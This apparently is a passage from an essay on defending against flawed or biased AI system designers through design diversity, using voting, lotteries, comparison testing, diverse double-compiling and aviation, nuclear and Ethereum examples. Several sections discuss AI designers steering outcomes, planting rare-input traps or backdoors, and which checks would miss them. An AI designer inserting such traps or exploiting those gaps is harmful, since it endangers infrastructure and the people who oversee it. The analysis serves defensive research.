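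Training a designer on separately chosen data would change a part of its lineage that usually stays the same across vendors. This would be expensive, and a designer that had never seen most public code would probably be worse at its job. Nobody seems to have tested how differently such a model would behave. Preliminary evidence from Goel and colleagues suggests that a new architecture may not be enough by itself to reduce the resemblance.

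Changing the instructions takes almost no effort, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably makes answers more varied. But more varied answers can still contain the same mistakes, and changing the style of prompt barely improved the results of voting in the experiment with 224 problems. Different instructions might therefore reduce a lean in one direction but do little about shared flaws.

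Program analysers and theorem provers follow fixed rules instead of learning from data. Ghanem argues that, for the kinds of fault they cover, they don't share a learned model's blind spots. But they cover only a small part of a designer's work. A prover can confirm that a controller restores full output within five seconds, but someone has to decide that it should, and no check of the design against that requirement will reveal a mistake in the requirement itself.

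Human designers are slow and expensive, and those who now work with AI assistants may add less diversity than the programmers in Almeida and colleagues' experiment did. A buyer can still learn something by giving people a small share of the work. Suppose engineers working without AI designed 30 of the invented utility's thousand controllers and chose the pause in half of them. Even with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, that result would show that the AI designer's 90 percent was unusual. But if the engineers had all learned from the same standard, as many inverter manufacturers had before 2016, they might also choose the pause 90 percent of the time.

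## Giving the same job to several designers

Once a buyer has found two or three designers that differ enough, the most direct way to use them is to give them all the same job. Each designer receives the same specification and delivers a complete design without seeing the others' designs. The buyer can then run the designs side by side and have them vote on every output, compare them during testing and keep one, or choose one by lot.

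### Voting and drawing lots

Voting protects well against a fault or a trap that only one design contains. If one of three controllers contained a trap set off by a single 64-bit number, random tests would almost certainly miss it, but the other two controllers would still outvote it when that number arrived. Voting protects only the outputs that the voter compares, so a voter that checks commands won't detect that one controller is also sending the plant's data to a stranger.

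Two designs can trigger a shutdown when they disagree, but a majority vote takes at least three. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, compares the two arrangements on the pessimistic assumption that faulty designs all fail in the same way. If each design has a 90 percent chance of being free of faults, the chance that at least two of three are faulty is 2.8 percent, while the chance that both members of a pair are faulty is 1 percent. A pair is therefore better than three designs, as well as cheaper, when stopping is safe.

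A buyer who worries only about flaws may not need a second designer. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) reports a test of "data diversity" on seven faults from the 1986 interceptor programs. When a program gave a wrong answer, the researchers moved each radar point by less than a real radar's error might be, then ran the program again. With up to three retries and the largest shifts, four of the faults never caused a final failure. Two others caused final failures 3 and 7 percent as often as before, and the last 75 percent as often. The calculation assumes that something can always recognise a wrong answer. The method also does not reduce the effect of a designer's lean, because one designer still makes every choice.

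Voting can even strengthen a bias. Suppose three designers each decide, separately for each job, whether a plant should pause during a voltage dip. The table compares taking a vote among their controllers with installing one of them at random.

| How often each designer chooses the pause | Pauses with a vote | Pauses with a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 97% | 90% |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 83% | 63% |
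| 90%, 50%, 50% | 70% | 63% |
| 90%, 10%, 10% | 17% | 37% |

A vote exaggerates whatever most of the designers prefer, while a random draw averages their preferences. Voting therefore entrenches any habit that most designers share, even though it suppresses a habit peculiar to one of them.

The random draw gives less protection against flaws. It doesn't change the average number of flawed controllers, but with three designers it keeps a flaw peculiar to one of them out of about two thirds of the controllers. The draw also limits steering by making it harder for a designer to target particular plants. A designer that needs its own controllers at three particular plants has a 1 in 27 chance of getting them, provided the buyer draws after the designs are submitted and the designers can't predict the result. A designer that needs only a few hundred controllers anywhere on the grid will still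 get them.

Buyers may find it hard to stick to a lottery, since it sometimes means installing the second-best design. But if they always pick the design that looks best, the designer best at meeting their visible criteria could win nearly every job, and its habits would again appear in most of the designs installed.

### Comparing designs during testing

Testing a program usually requires someone to know the right answer for each input. In back-to-back testing, also called comparison testing, a computer feeds the same inputs to two or more versions of the program, and people investigate only when the outputs differ. This lets them run far more tests than anyone could check by hand.

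Comparison testing misses a failure when all the versions give the same wrong answer, because there is no disagreement to investigate. Knight's report says that the many coincident failures in the 1986 experiment first made the method look dangerous for critical software, but on closer study, faults that caused failures on exactly the same inputs turned out to be very rare. For example, two student programs shared a mistake that made one fail on 231 inputs and the other on only 37 of those. Comparison exposes the first program's fault on the other 194 inputs. Once someone corrects it, the two programs disagree on the remaining 37, which exposes the second program's fault.

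AI designers may offer less of this protection, because more than half the pairs of faulty programs written by coding agents failed on identical inputs. If both programs in such a pair also gave the same wrong outputs, comparing them would never reveal the fault.

Even so, comparison can do much better than voting. The main fault that the agent-written programs appear to share decides the vote in 31 percent of groups of three. Comparison misses it only when all three programs have it, which happens in 4.7 percent of groups, because a single correct program disagrees with the others. This works only if the buyer runs enough inputs to trigger the fault and whoever investigates the disagreement doesn't simply side with the majority.

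Disagreements can also reveal problems in the specification. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each programmed a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. Back-to-back testing found seven faults, all caused by omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five affected one version and two affected two versions, so in each case at least one team had read the requirement correctly.

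The method is less useful against steering than against flaws, because a trap triggered only by a rare input will probably not show up in the tests. The design the buyer keeps also retains all of its bias, unless the buyer uses the disagreements between the designs to tighten the specification.

### Compilers, where outputs must agree

Compilers suit this method especially well. A compiler translates *source code*, which people can read, into a *binary*, which a computer can run. Two C compilers may produce very different binaries from the same program, but both binaries should print the same result. In *differential testing*, a computer writes large numbers of random programs, compiles each with two compilers, and checks whether the results differ. The programs must avoid cases that C leaves undefined, because two correct compilers may handle them differently. *Countering Trusting Trust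 through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010; first published in 2005) notes that such tests find compiler defects but are extremely unlikely to find a deliberately hidden trap.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such a trap in 1984. He altered a C compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. The compiler also recognised its own source code and added both changes to every new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete the changes from the source, which would look clean but still produce a rigged compiler when compiled with the existing binary. He used the rigged compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

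In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) develops a test for this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The test uses the suspect compiler, A, and a second compiler, T. In the common case, where A's makers compiled its source with A itself, the test has four steps.

1. Compile A's source with A. The result should match A bit for bit. A rigged compiler passes this step too, so it only confirms that the tester has the right source, settings and libraries.
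2. Compile A's source with T. The result, B, will not match A, because T translates the source into different machine instructions. But B should behave as A's source says it should.
3. Compile A's source again, this time with B.
4. Compare the result with A. If A is honest, then A and B are two translations of one program, so they must give the same output for the same input. The result of step 3 should therefore be identical to A, down to the last bit.

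If A is rigged, there is no reason to expect T to put the trap into B, so B produces a clean compiler that differs from A. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate trap.

The method assumes that T is "trusted", which Wheeler defines as justified confidence that the compiler contains nothing that would affect the result of this test. T can be slow, have bugs that don't affect the test, or even contain malicious code meant for other programs. It must handle the language features that A's source uses, and A's source must describe a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. The tester needs similar confidence in the computers, the program that compares the files, and the way the files were obtained.

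If T contained the same trap as A, it would pass the trap to B, and step 4 would show a perfect match. An attacker therefore has to corrupt both compilers, or all of them if the tester repeats the procedure with more. Wheeler argues that the failures Knight and Leveson found are not a serious objection, because the test uses only one input, A's source, and two compilers are very unlikely to insert the same self-copying trap by accident. The test does depend on nobody having deliberately put the same trap in T, and a buyer would have much less reason to be confident of that if the same AI model had written both compilers.

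A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source. The source could still be harmful, so people have to review it. The method also depends on a compiler's source determining exactly what the compiler should output. A controller's specification doesn't determine its code in the same way. If two AI designers produce different controllers from one specification, there is no third file that both should match.

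### Correct designs that differ

Designers given the same engineering job will usually produce different designs. If two designers plan a bridge for the same road, one might propose a steel arch and the other concrete beams on piers in the river. Almost every measurement will differ, but both bridges may carry the required load. Likewise, two sound designs for a computer network may place their backup links in different cities. These differences are not evidence of a fault or of steering.

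The buyer can still ask narrower questions that have only one answer. For example, both designers could calculate how far the arch will sag under a 40-tonne truck, and their figures should nearly agree. Comparing them tests the calculation but not the decision to build an arch.

Correct designs can disagree even when a problem seems to have a single answer. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) describes how this can happen when programs compare numbers of limited precision. Each version rounds its calculations slightly differently, so nobody can guarantee that all the versions' results will fall on the same side of a threshold.

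Suppose a specification requires a plant to stop supplying current if the voltage is below 0.9 of normal, and then to take two minutes to return to full output. Three controllers calculate the voltage as 0.899998, 0.900001 and 0.900003. All three are within the permitted error, but the first controller stops supplying current and the other two continue. A small tolerance in the vote doesn't help, because the outputs are now zero and full power, and may differ for the next two minutes.

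A second threshold can also eliminate the majority. Suppose the plant must also halve its output if the frequency exceeds 60.5 hertz, and the two controllers still running calculate 60.50001 and 60.49999. The three controllers, all correct, now order zero, half and full power.

Rounding doesn't guarantee that the voltages will match. Rounded to three decimal places, all three become 0.900, but calculations of 0.899499 and 0.899502 would become 0.899 and 0.900. The controllers could instead exchange their voltage figures and all use the middle one. But then the specification would have to require every design to calculate the voltage and share it at a specified point, which leaves the designers less room to differ.

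Other problems have several correct answers for reasons unrelated to rounding. For example, two routes between the same cities may be equally long. In *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, Pullum considers the lack of a way to handle multiple correct results one of the main limits on N-version programming in practice.

Legitimate differences do help a buyer who is looking for leans, since each one marks a choice that the specification left open. The direction of the differences is more informative than their number. Suppose two designers work on the same 30 controllers. One chooses the pause 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, and their choices are otherwise unrelated. They will disagree on about 15 jobs, and in 13 or 14 of these the first designer will have chosen the pause. Two designers that both choose it 90 percent of the time will still disagree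 on about five jobs, but neither will favour the pause more than the other.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Those two designers with the same lean would agree on 82 percent of jobs, whether or not the pause was the right answer. Agreement is evidence for an answer only to the extent that the designers would have disagreed if the answer were wrong.

The number of possible answers also affects how often wrong versions agree. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) separates agreement from correctness in its model of voting. If a program can only answer yes or no, any two wrong versions must agree. With 101 possible answers and every wrong one equally likely, two versions that erred independently would agree 1 percent of the time. A mistake shared by both versions removes this advantage.

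Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, found this problem when they combined ten fairly small coding models. With perfect selection, the combined models could have solved up to 83 percent more problems than the best single model. But selecting the programs that most resembled the others favoured common wrong answers, which the researchers call a "popularity trap". Selecting a varied set of programs achieved up to 95 percent of what was possible. This works when tests can then identify the correct program in the set, as they could here, but no test can settle a choice between two acceptable designs.

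### What a second design costs

Writing a second version used to take so much work that people rarely had one to compare. *Floating-Point Symbolic Execution* describes how two research teams happened to add the same feature to KLEE, a software testing tool, and calls the chance to compare their work rare. Coding agents could now write a second version of almost any such feature, and Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with producing many versions.

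Specifying the work still takes a lot of effort. In a NASA experiment that Bishop describes, each team asked an average of 150 questions about the specification, compared with 11 in a later experiment. Someone had to answer the questions and send any correction to every team. An AI designer that asks fewer questions may save the buyer time but may also be making more of the choices itself.

The later costs depend on how the buyer uses the designs. If the designs are combined by voting, all of them must stay in service, and every change to the requirements must be made and tested in each one. If the utility chooses designs by random draw, it has several kinds of controller to repair and update. Comparing the designs and keeping one costs the least because the utility can discard the duplicates after testing, although engineers still have to investigate where the designs disagree.

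It is harder to judge whether the money would do more good elsewhere. *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Knight, 1986) argues that reliability comparisons mean little unless both approaches receive the same budget, because enough testing could make almost any program reliable. NASA and its university partners originally planned such a comparison but couldn't afford enough versions. The experiments with AI-written programs haven't settled the question either, because they didn't give a single design the money saved by not producing, checking and maintaining the others.

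### What machine-checked proof adds

A machine-checked proof covers every possible input, including those that random tests would miss. If a proof establishes a property, a second design adds little assurance about that property.

*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that asks a language model for alternative versions of a function, discards any that fail to compile or fail the tests, and then uses a program to prove that each remaining version does the same thing as the original. From 30 functions in real cryptography and multimedia software, the tool produced 234 alternatives proven equivalent to the originals, of which 126 were still distinct after compilation. It runs several versions together and stops execution if their results differ.

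Combining several versions of a function protects against compiler bugs, since the compiler may mistranslate one version and not another. The versions are safe to combine because each is proven to do exactly what the original function does. But this also means that any mistake or bias in the original's behaviour appears in all of them, so comparing them would not expose the original designer's choices.

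Proving individual properties leaves a designer more room to choose how the controller behaves. Suppose two controllers each come with a valid proof that the plant returns to full output within five seconds of a voltage dip. One jumps to full power after a tenth of a second, and the other rises steadily over four seconds. A thousand plants jumping at once could disturb the grid in a way that gradual rises would not. If the designer also drafts the properties to be proved, it can leave out a limit on how fast the output may rise.

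A buyer who compares the two controllers could notice the difference and add that limit. Every later design would then need a proof that it complies. If both designers had chosen the jump, the comparison would have given the buyer no reason to think of the limit.

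## Aircraft, nuclear plants and Ethereum as working examples

Aircraft makers, nuclear regulators and the people who run the Ethereum network all rely partly on designs made by different people or in different ways. They do this to keep a single fault from affecting every copy of a design at once, not to limit any designer's influence. But they have used diverse designs for years, under conditions that laboratory experiments can't reproduce.

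### Two ways to build a flight computer

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's movements into commands for the wing and tail surfaces. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two types of flight computer, made by different manufacturers and using different processors. Each computer contains a command channel, which moves a surface, and a monitoring channel, which checks the command. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) reports that each channel in each type of computer has its own software, making four separate pieces in all.

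If the two channels disagree by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The aircraft has four such computers, and any one of them can control it, so a computer can safely shut down during flight.

The designs still have much in common. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the two channels of a computer have basically the same hardware. The two types of computer differ more, because each has its own functional specification. One runs the elaborate functions, and the other has simpler software that leaves some of them out. Having separate specifications gives some protection against a mistake in one of them.

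Airbus also found that as the number of component suppliers shrank, two teams choosing parts independently became more likely to pick some of the same ones. The company now has the teams agree to choose different parts. Traverse and colleagues call this a move from "random" dissimilarity to managed dissimilarity, and it works only because the teams talk to each other.

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three identical flight computers. Each contains three computing lanes, with processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD, and each processor needs its own compiler. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes how the lanes and computers vote. Within a computer, two lanes can shut out a third that gives a wrong output. Each computer then compares its command with those of the other two and sends on the middle value. If the three commands were 4.0, 4.1 and 9.0 degrees, the control surface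 would move 4.1 degrees.

| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | One kind in each type of computer | Three kinds in every computer |
| Software | Four programs | Probably one program, compiled three ways |
| Response to disagreement | The computer disconnects and another takes over | The majority shuts out the odd lane |
| If all the main computers fail | Mechanical control of the rudder and stabiliser | Simpler electronics, plus cables to a few surfaces |

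### Why Boeing gave up separate programs

Pilgrim, who worked for the company that made the computers, recalled in an online discussion that Boeing originally planned to use three programming languages, C, Ada and PL/M. The final software used a subset of Ada on all three processors.

The best-known explanation comes from Boeing engineer Y. C. Yeh, whose *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (1998) presents triple redundancy of all the hardware as central to the system. Another of Yeh's articles, summarised by Ashmore and colleagues, gives the reason for dropping separate software. During work on the 7J7, an earlier project that led to the 777's flight controls, the separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that their independence was damaged beyond repair.

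The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) gives a more mundane reason. A source close to the supplier told the newspaper that three teams began writing the 777's software, but their requests for clarification slowed the work until Boeing had one team write a single program. The accounts disagree about which project had this trouble, but they agree that answering the teams' questions took time and brought their understanding closer together.

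The 777 probably ended up with one program, but this isn't certain. Ashmore and colleagues write that different teams developed the software for each lane, but they also conclude that most of the dissimilarity came from the hardware and compilers. A single program fits that conclusion better, and it also fits Yeh's explanation.

Different processors and compilers protect against a faulty chip or a mistranslated instruction, but not against a mistake in the program itself. On several early test flights, the 777's rudder appeared to move about two degrees further than commanded, and the computers shut down all rudder control. The Seattle Times reports that this happened because the programmers hadn't anticipated how much the tail would flex. Nine lanes running that program would all have made the same error.

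### What the flying record can show

Traverse and colleagues describe two flights on which having a second type of computer helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both computers of one type overheated, because a batch contained a component that didn't meet the required temperature range. On an A340, a peculiar hardware failure temporarily disabled all three primary computers. The other type of computer remained available both times. These were hardware failures, so they support using different equipment more than writing different software.

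In a third, less favorable case, an Airbus A330 touched down in Taipei on 14 June 2020 and all three of its primary flight computers shut down almost at once. The ground spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers stopped working. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway, with all 87 people on board safe, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

The command and monitoring channels in these computers were not synchronised closely enough, so they read slightly different inputs and disagreed. The comparison between channels, which was meant to catch faults, then disconnected them and took the computers out of service. This happened in all three computers because they shared a design. Correct programs can disagree in much the same way when their results fall on different sides of a threshold. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had been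 used on more than 8.7 million flights without anyone seeing this kind of failure.

The safety record of Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft is too short to show how much diversity helps. These aircraft had flown 40 million hours when Traverse and colleagues wrote. At the permitted rate of about one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the expected number of failures in that time is 0.04. Even a perfect record over 40 million hours would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was below about 75 per billion hours, and an aircraft with one program could have the same record as an aircraft with four.

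Airbus develops each program to the strictest standard and treats the differences between programs as an extra precaution, so its safety case doesn't depend on diversity.

### Nuclear protection systems

A reactor's protection system detects dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure, and shuts the reactor down. A typical system has four channels with separate sensors and power supplies, and it acts when any two channels detect the problem. Separate channels protect against a broken part, but if all four run the same software, one mistake in that software could disable the whole system. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

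The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its basic policy on software failures that affect every channel of a protection system in 1993. A company that wants to install a digital protection system must consider each accident in the plant's safety analysis and assume that the software fails in every channel. If that would disable a safety function, the plant needs a backup that performs the same function or a different one that gives adequate protection, and the company must show that the same fault is unlikely to disable both. The control room also needs displays and switches that let operators start the critical safety functions without relying on the software.

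The backup can be a simple analogue circuit, or even an operator if there is enough time to act, so N-version programming is not required. NRC guidance from the 1990s lists six kinds of diversity, and having different people do the design is only one of them. A 2011 NRC guide that Ashmore and colleagues quote also warns that programs written from the same requirements may not fail independently.

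In May 2023 the commissioners widened the policy. Companies still have to assess common-cause failures, but they can now use a plant's risk analysis to decide how much protection each failure needs. They can also rely on measures other than diversity, such as design techniques that prevent a fault or limit its effects, if they provide a justification proportionate to the risk. The policy still requires independent and diverse manual controls.

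There is a decent case for the change. A second automatic system costs money, needs maintenance and can shut down a reactor for no reason. If the expense leads a utility to keep ageing analogue equipment, the diversity rule may not make the plant safer. But an argument that careful design has made a shared fault unlikely depends heavily on the judgment of the people making it, as does an argument for diversity. According to Ashmore and colleagues, international regulators acknowledged in 2022 that the choice of diverse methods currently rests on engineering judgment, with limited support from research.

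A clear American example of a diverse backup working comes from hardware at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey. Twice in four days in February 1983, both circuit breakers that should have shut down the reactor failed to open on an automatic signal. The signal worked through one kind of release mechanism, which had stuck in both breakers. Operators shut the reactor down with the manual switch, which also activated a second kind. The backup worked even though both mechanisms were in the same breaker, because they had different weak spots.

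Nuclear reactors need automatic shutdowns too rarely for anyone to measure how much diverse software helps. If a hundred reactors each needed one shutdown a year, it would take a century to observe 10,000 of them, and a good protection system might not fail in any.

### Ethereum's clients

Ethereum, a public ledger kept by thousands of computers, provides far more evidence about failures. Its *validators* deposit ether, the network's currency, and vote on which blocks of transactions to add. Each validator relies on two programs, called *clients*. An execution client, such as Geth, Nethermind or Besu, processes transactions, and a consensus client, such as Prysm, Lighthouse or Teku, handles the voting. Separate teams write these clients in several languages from public specifications.

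The clients share specifications and a large set of tests, which leave little room for disagreement about whether a block is valid. Some clients also share code. Erigon, an execution client, began as a modified copy of Geth, and the main consensus clients use the same library to check signatures. A fault in that library could affect all of them, even if validators were spread evenly among the clients.

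Ethereum *finalises* a block (treats it as permanent) when validators with at least two thirds of the deposited ether have voted for it. The effect of a faulty client therefore depends on the share of validators running it.

| Share using the faulty client | If the client stops working | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Under one third | The others keep finalising blocks | The others finalise the correct chain |
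| One third to two thirds | Finalisation stops | Neither chain is finalised |
| Over two thirds | Finalisation stops | The invalid chain is finalised |

The failure in the middle row is expensive but recoverable. When finalisation stops for more than a few rounds of voting, the protocol starts to drain the deposits of validators that aren't voting on the chain. After *t* rounds, each has about exp(−*t*²/2²⁵) of its deposit left. Suppose 40 percent of validators disappear. The other 60 percent regain a two-thirds majority once the missing validators' deposits have shrunk by a quarter, since 60/(60 + 30) is two thirds. That takes about 3,100 rounds of 6.4 minutes each, or two weeks. Most operators would repair or replace the client much sooner.

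The bottom row is worse because the faulty validators have finalised the wrong chain. The protocol punishes validators that cast contradictory votes, to prevent cheating, and the faulty validators would have to cast one to return promptly to the correct chain. If 70 percent of validators had finalised the wrong chain, their deposits on the correct chain would have to shrink by nearly four fifths before the other 30 percent had a two-thirds majority.

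### Three client failures

On 21 January 2024, several versions of the Ethereum client Nethermind couldn't process a valid block. About 8 percent of validators dropped out until operators installed a corrected version, which the team released within hours. The network kept finalising blocks. While the network is finalising blocks, an offline validator loses roughly what it would have earned, about a ten-thousandth of an ether per hour on a deposit of 32.

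Prysm's failure on 4 December 2025 came closer to stopping finalisation. Votes from nodes that were apparently out of step made Prysm rebuild old states of the ledger, which overloaded it. Its developers reported that validators missed 248 of 1,344 blocks over about four and a half hours and lost about 382 ether in rewards, then worth a little over a million dollars. Participation fell to 75 percent, about eight points above the level at which finalisation stops. Lighthouse had a larger share than Prysm at the time, around half by some estimates, so the same fault in Lighthouse would have stopped finalisation.

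The third failure happened on Holesky, a test network where the ether has no value. After an upgrade on 24 February 2025, Geth, Nethermind and Besu all had the wrong address for the contract that handles deposits. They accepted an invalid block, which Erigon and Reth rejected. More than two thirds of validators voted for the wrong chain, and Holesky took two weeks to finalise blocks again. Because three teams had made the same mistake, a rule that kept each client below one third would not have prevented the failure.

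Something similar had happened on the main network in May 2023, when old votes overloaded both Prysm and Teku. Finalisation stopped twice, once for about 25 minutes and once for more than an hour.

### The campaign to spread client shares

Ethereum's developers and volunteers have spent years urging operators to leave the most popular clients. Prysm had about two thirds of validators in early 2022 and fell below half later that year. Geth's estimated share was about 84 percent in January 2024. The Nethermind failure that month drew attention to how much worse a fault in Geth would be, and large operators began to switch, including Coinbase, which had run all its validators on Geth and added Nethermind. By 2025 most estimates put Geth's share at around half.

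These figures are rough, particularly for execution clients, because a validator doesn't reveal which one it uses and researchers rely partly on surveys. They also count clients by name, so they would show the same diversity even if several teams had the same AI model write their clients.

The campaign comes closest of the three examples to limiting one designer's influence, since it tries to reduce the most popular designer's share before anything goes wrong. But its purpose is still to contain faults, and it does less about choices the rules leave open, such as how much computation to allow in a block. The validator that proposes a block can raise or lower this limit by about 0.1 percent, and most operators keep their client's default setting. In 2025 the client teams agreed on a common default of 60 million units, twice the limit at the start of the year, so operators who never changed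 the setting voted for that limit whichever client they ran.

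## Dividing the work among designers

A buyer who can't afford to have everything designed twice can divide the work instead, for example by having two designers each make 500 of the invented utility's thousand controllers. This reduces each designer's share of the whole and, sometimes, how much of the whole it can see. But each controller still has only one designer, so there is no rival design that might expose a mistake in it.

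### What a smaller share does to a lean

Suppose the controllers involve 1,000 open choices in total, and one designer picks option X 80 percent of the time. Working alone, it picks X 800 times. If it splits the work equally with a designer that picks X 20 percent of the time, the total falls to 500, but if the second designer also picks X 80 percent of the time, the total stays at 800.

Suppose the same question comes up for all 1,000 controllers, each designer has a fixed answer to it, and half the available designers choose X. A single designer would then choose X either 0 or 1,000 times, which is 500 away from an even split. If *n* designers whose answers are unrelated share the work equally, the typical distance from an even split (the standard deviation) is 500/√*n*, or about 167 for nine designers. If their answers are correlated, the effective number of designers replaces *n*. *Diversity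 Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives that number for yes-or-no answers like these.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. If designers' habits were equally correlated, nine designers would typically be 339 away from an even split, and an unlimited number would still be 313 away. Design habits could be more or less correlated than errors about sentences. But in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were equivalent to only about 1.6 independent ones.

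This calculation assumes that the available designers are evenly split between the two answers. If 80 percent of them habitually choose X, adding designers brings the total closer to 800, not 500. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a similar shared bias when 15 fairly small models estimated unknown quantities. Averaging the estimates would have reduced the overall bias almost fourfold if the models' biases had been independent, but it didn't reduce the bias at all because every model's average error was in the same direction.

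### Where to divide

Dividing the work by component is convenient because most projects already come in parts. But if one designer makes all the controllers and another makes all the billing software, the first designer's habits still affect every plant. To limit the effect of one designer's bias, the buyer has to divide jobs of the same kind among several designers.

Dividing by region does this across the grid as a whole, but not within any one region. Suppose half the plants are in the north and half in the south, and one designer chooses the pause 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. If the first designer takes the north and the second takes the south, a voltage dip in the north makes about 450 plants pause, and a dip in the south about 50. If the designers share both regions equally, a dip in either one makes about 250 plants pause. A grid with 300 megawatts in reserve could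 cope with a dip in either region if the designers share both, but not with a dip in the north if they each take one. Separate regions also have an advantage, since an attack that works only on one designer's controllers would leave the other region intact.

A buyer can also rotate designers over time, but early choices tend to persist. In the VIBench tests by Catal and colleagues, coding agents carried their first choice of provider into unrelated files. Suppose the designer that picks X 80 percent of the time makes the first 500 choices, 400 of them X. Its successor makes the next 500 and would pick X 20 percent of the time, but it copies its predecessor's choices in half its jobs. The successor then picks X 250 times instead of 100, which brings the total to 650.

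Rotation can be useful even when old equipment stays in place. In *Increasing Network Resiliency by Optimally Assigning Diverse Variants to Routing Nodes*, Newell, Obenshain and colleagues (2013) simulated a communications network that grew from 8 nodes to 20. When they chose software only for the new nodes, at least 95 percent as many connections survived attacks as when they chose software afresh for every node.

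Dividing by layer gives one designer the foundation of a system and another the parts built on it. A British plan for telecoms suppliers that the government considered high-risk, such as Huawei, combined division by layer, region and share. According to government evidence published by the UK Parliament, the plan barred these suppliers from the network's core and from sensitive locations, and limited them to 35 percent of the access network, which connects phones to the core. The government later decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks altogether.

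### Hiding the whole design

Chipmakers have tried dividing the work by layer to keep a factory from copying or tampering with a chip. A chip has transistors at the bottom and layers of wiring above them. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted factory makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a trusted factory, which can be less advanced, adds the rest. The first factory sees what *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) calls a "sea of largely unconnected gates", and the second sees wiring without the gates. *TetrisLock* (2025) applies the idea to software that compiles quantum circuits.

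*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the method to a proposal two American universities made to DARPA, the US defence research agency, in about 2006. Test chips had almost no faults and were about 5 percent slower. Even so, the method was still not part of the normal supply chain by 2020, partly because it needs two factories that have compatible processes and are willing to work together.

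It is also unclear how well the method hides a design. Design software tends to place connected parts close together, so an attacker can guess the hidden connections from the distances. The first published attack correctly guessed 96 percent of them on average, in circuits of up to about 3,500 gates. Later attacks of this type guessed at most about 5 percent correctly in a circuit of 847,000 gates. But a different attack, which ignored distances, reconstructed a circuit of 94,000 gates that was logically equivalent to the original.

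An AI designer could probably guess much of a part that was hidden from it, especially if a closely related model had designed that part. Hiding the whole design also doesn't correct a designer's bias, because the designer can follow a habit without knowing the rest of the system. And it may cause flaws if the designer can't check how its part will fit with the others.

### When one bad part is enough

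Each additional designer could also insert something harmful. Suppose each designer has a 2 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and a corrupt designer rigs all its controllers to shut down on the same day. If one designer makes all 1,000 controllers, there is a 2 percent chance that all of them are rigged. If five designers make 200 each, the chance that at least one designer is corrupt is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. The expected number of rigged controllers is 20 in both cases.

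Whether dividing the work helps depends on how much damage one corrupt designer can do. If the grid can lose 300 megawatts, it survives the loss of one designer's 200 plants but not of two designers' 400. The chance of a blackout then falls from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent, the chance that at least two of the five designers are corrupt. But if any rigged controller can shut down all the others through a shared network, the chance of a blackout rises to 9.6 percent, the chance that at least one designer is corrupt.

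These figures change if the designers share a lineage. If the same planted training data would corrupt either all five or none, the chance of a blackout is 2 percent in both situations, so dividing the work does not change the risk.

One bad part can compromise a chip built from several makers' parts. Manufacturers increasingly assemble processors from *chiplets*, small chips that share memory and a common connecting layer. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one malicious chiplet could spy on the others' messages. It could also forge the messages that keep their memory consistent, and so change data that the operating system had put off limits. The paper reviews a remedy in which a trusted factory makes the connecting layer and builds in circuits that check every message, which slows the system by about 4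 percent on average. This isolates the chiplets from one another, but they all depend on whoever designed the connecting layer.

### The designer in the middle

In any divided project, someone has to decide where the parts meet, write the shared specification and assemble the results. If an AI designer does this, it may have more influence than its share of the work suggests. Suppose the designer that picks X 80 percent of the time writes the specification, which settles 200 of the 1,000 choices. If it then splits the other 800 equally with the 20 percent designer, the total is 160 + 400 = 560 Xs instead of 500. This count understates its influence, because choices in the specification constrain every part.

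Secrecy can also fail at the centre. Perez and Pagliarini note that split manufacturing is pointless if someone inside the design company passes the full circuit plan to the untrusted factory. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, provides a way to score how severe an attack becomes when people at different stages of production cooperate.

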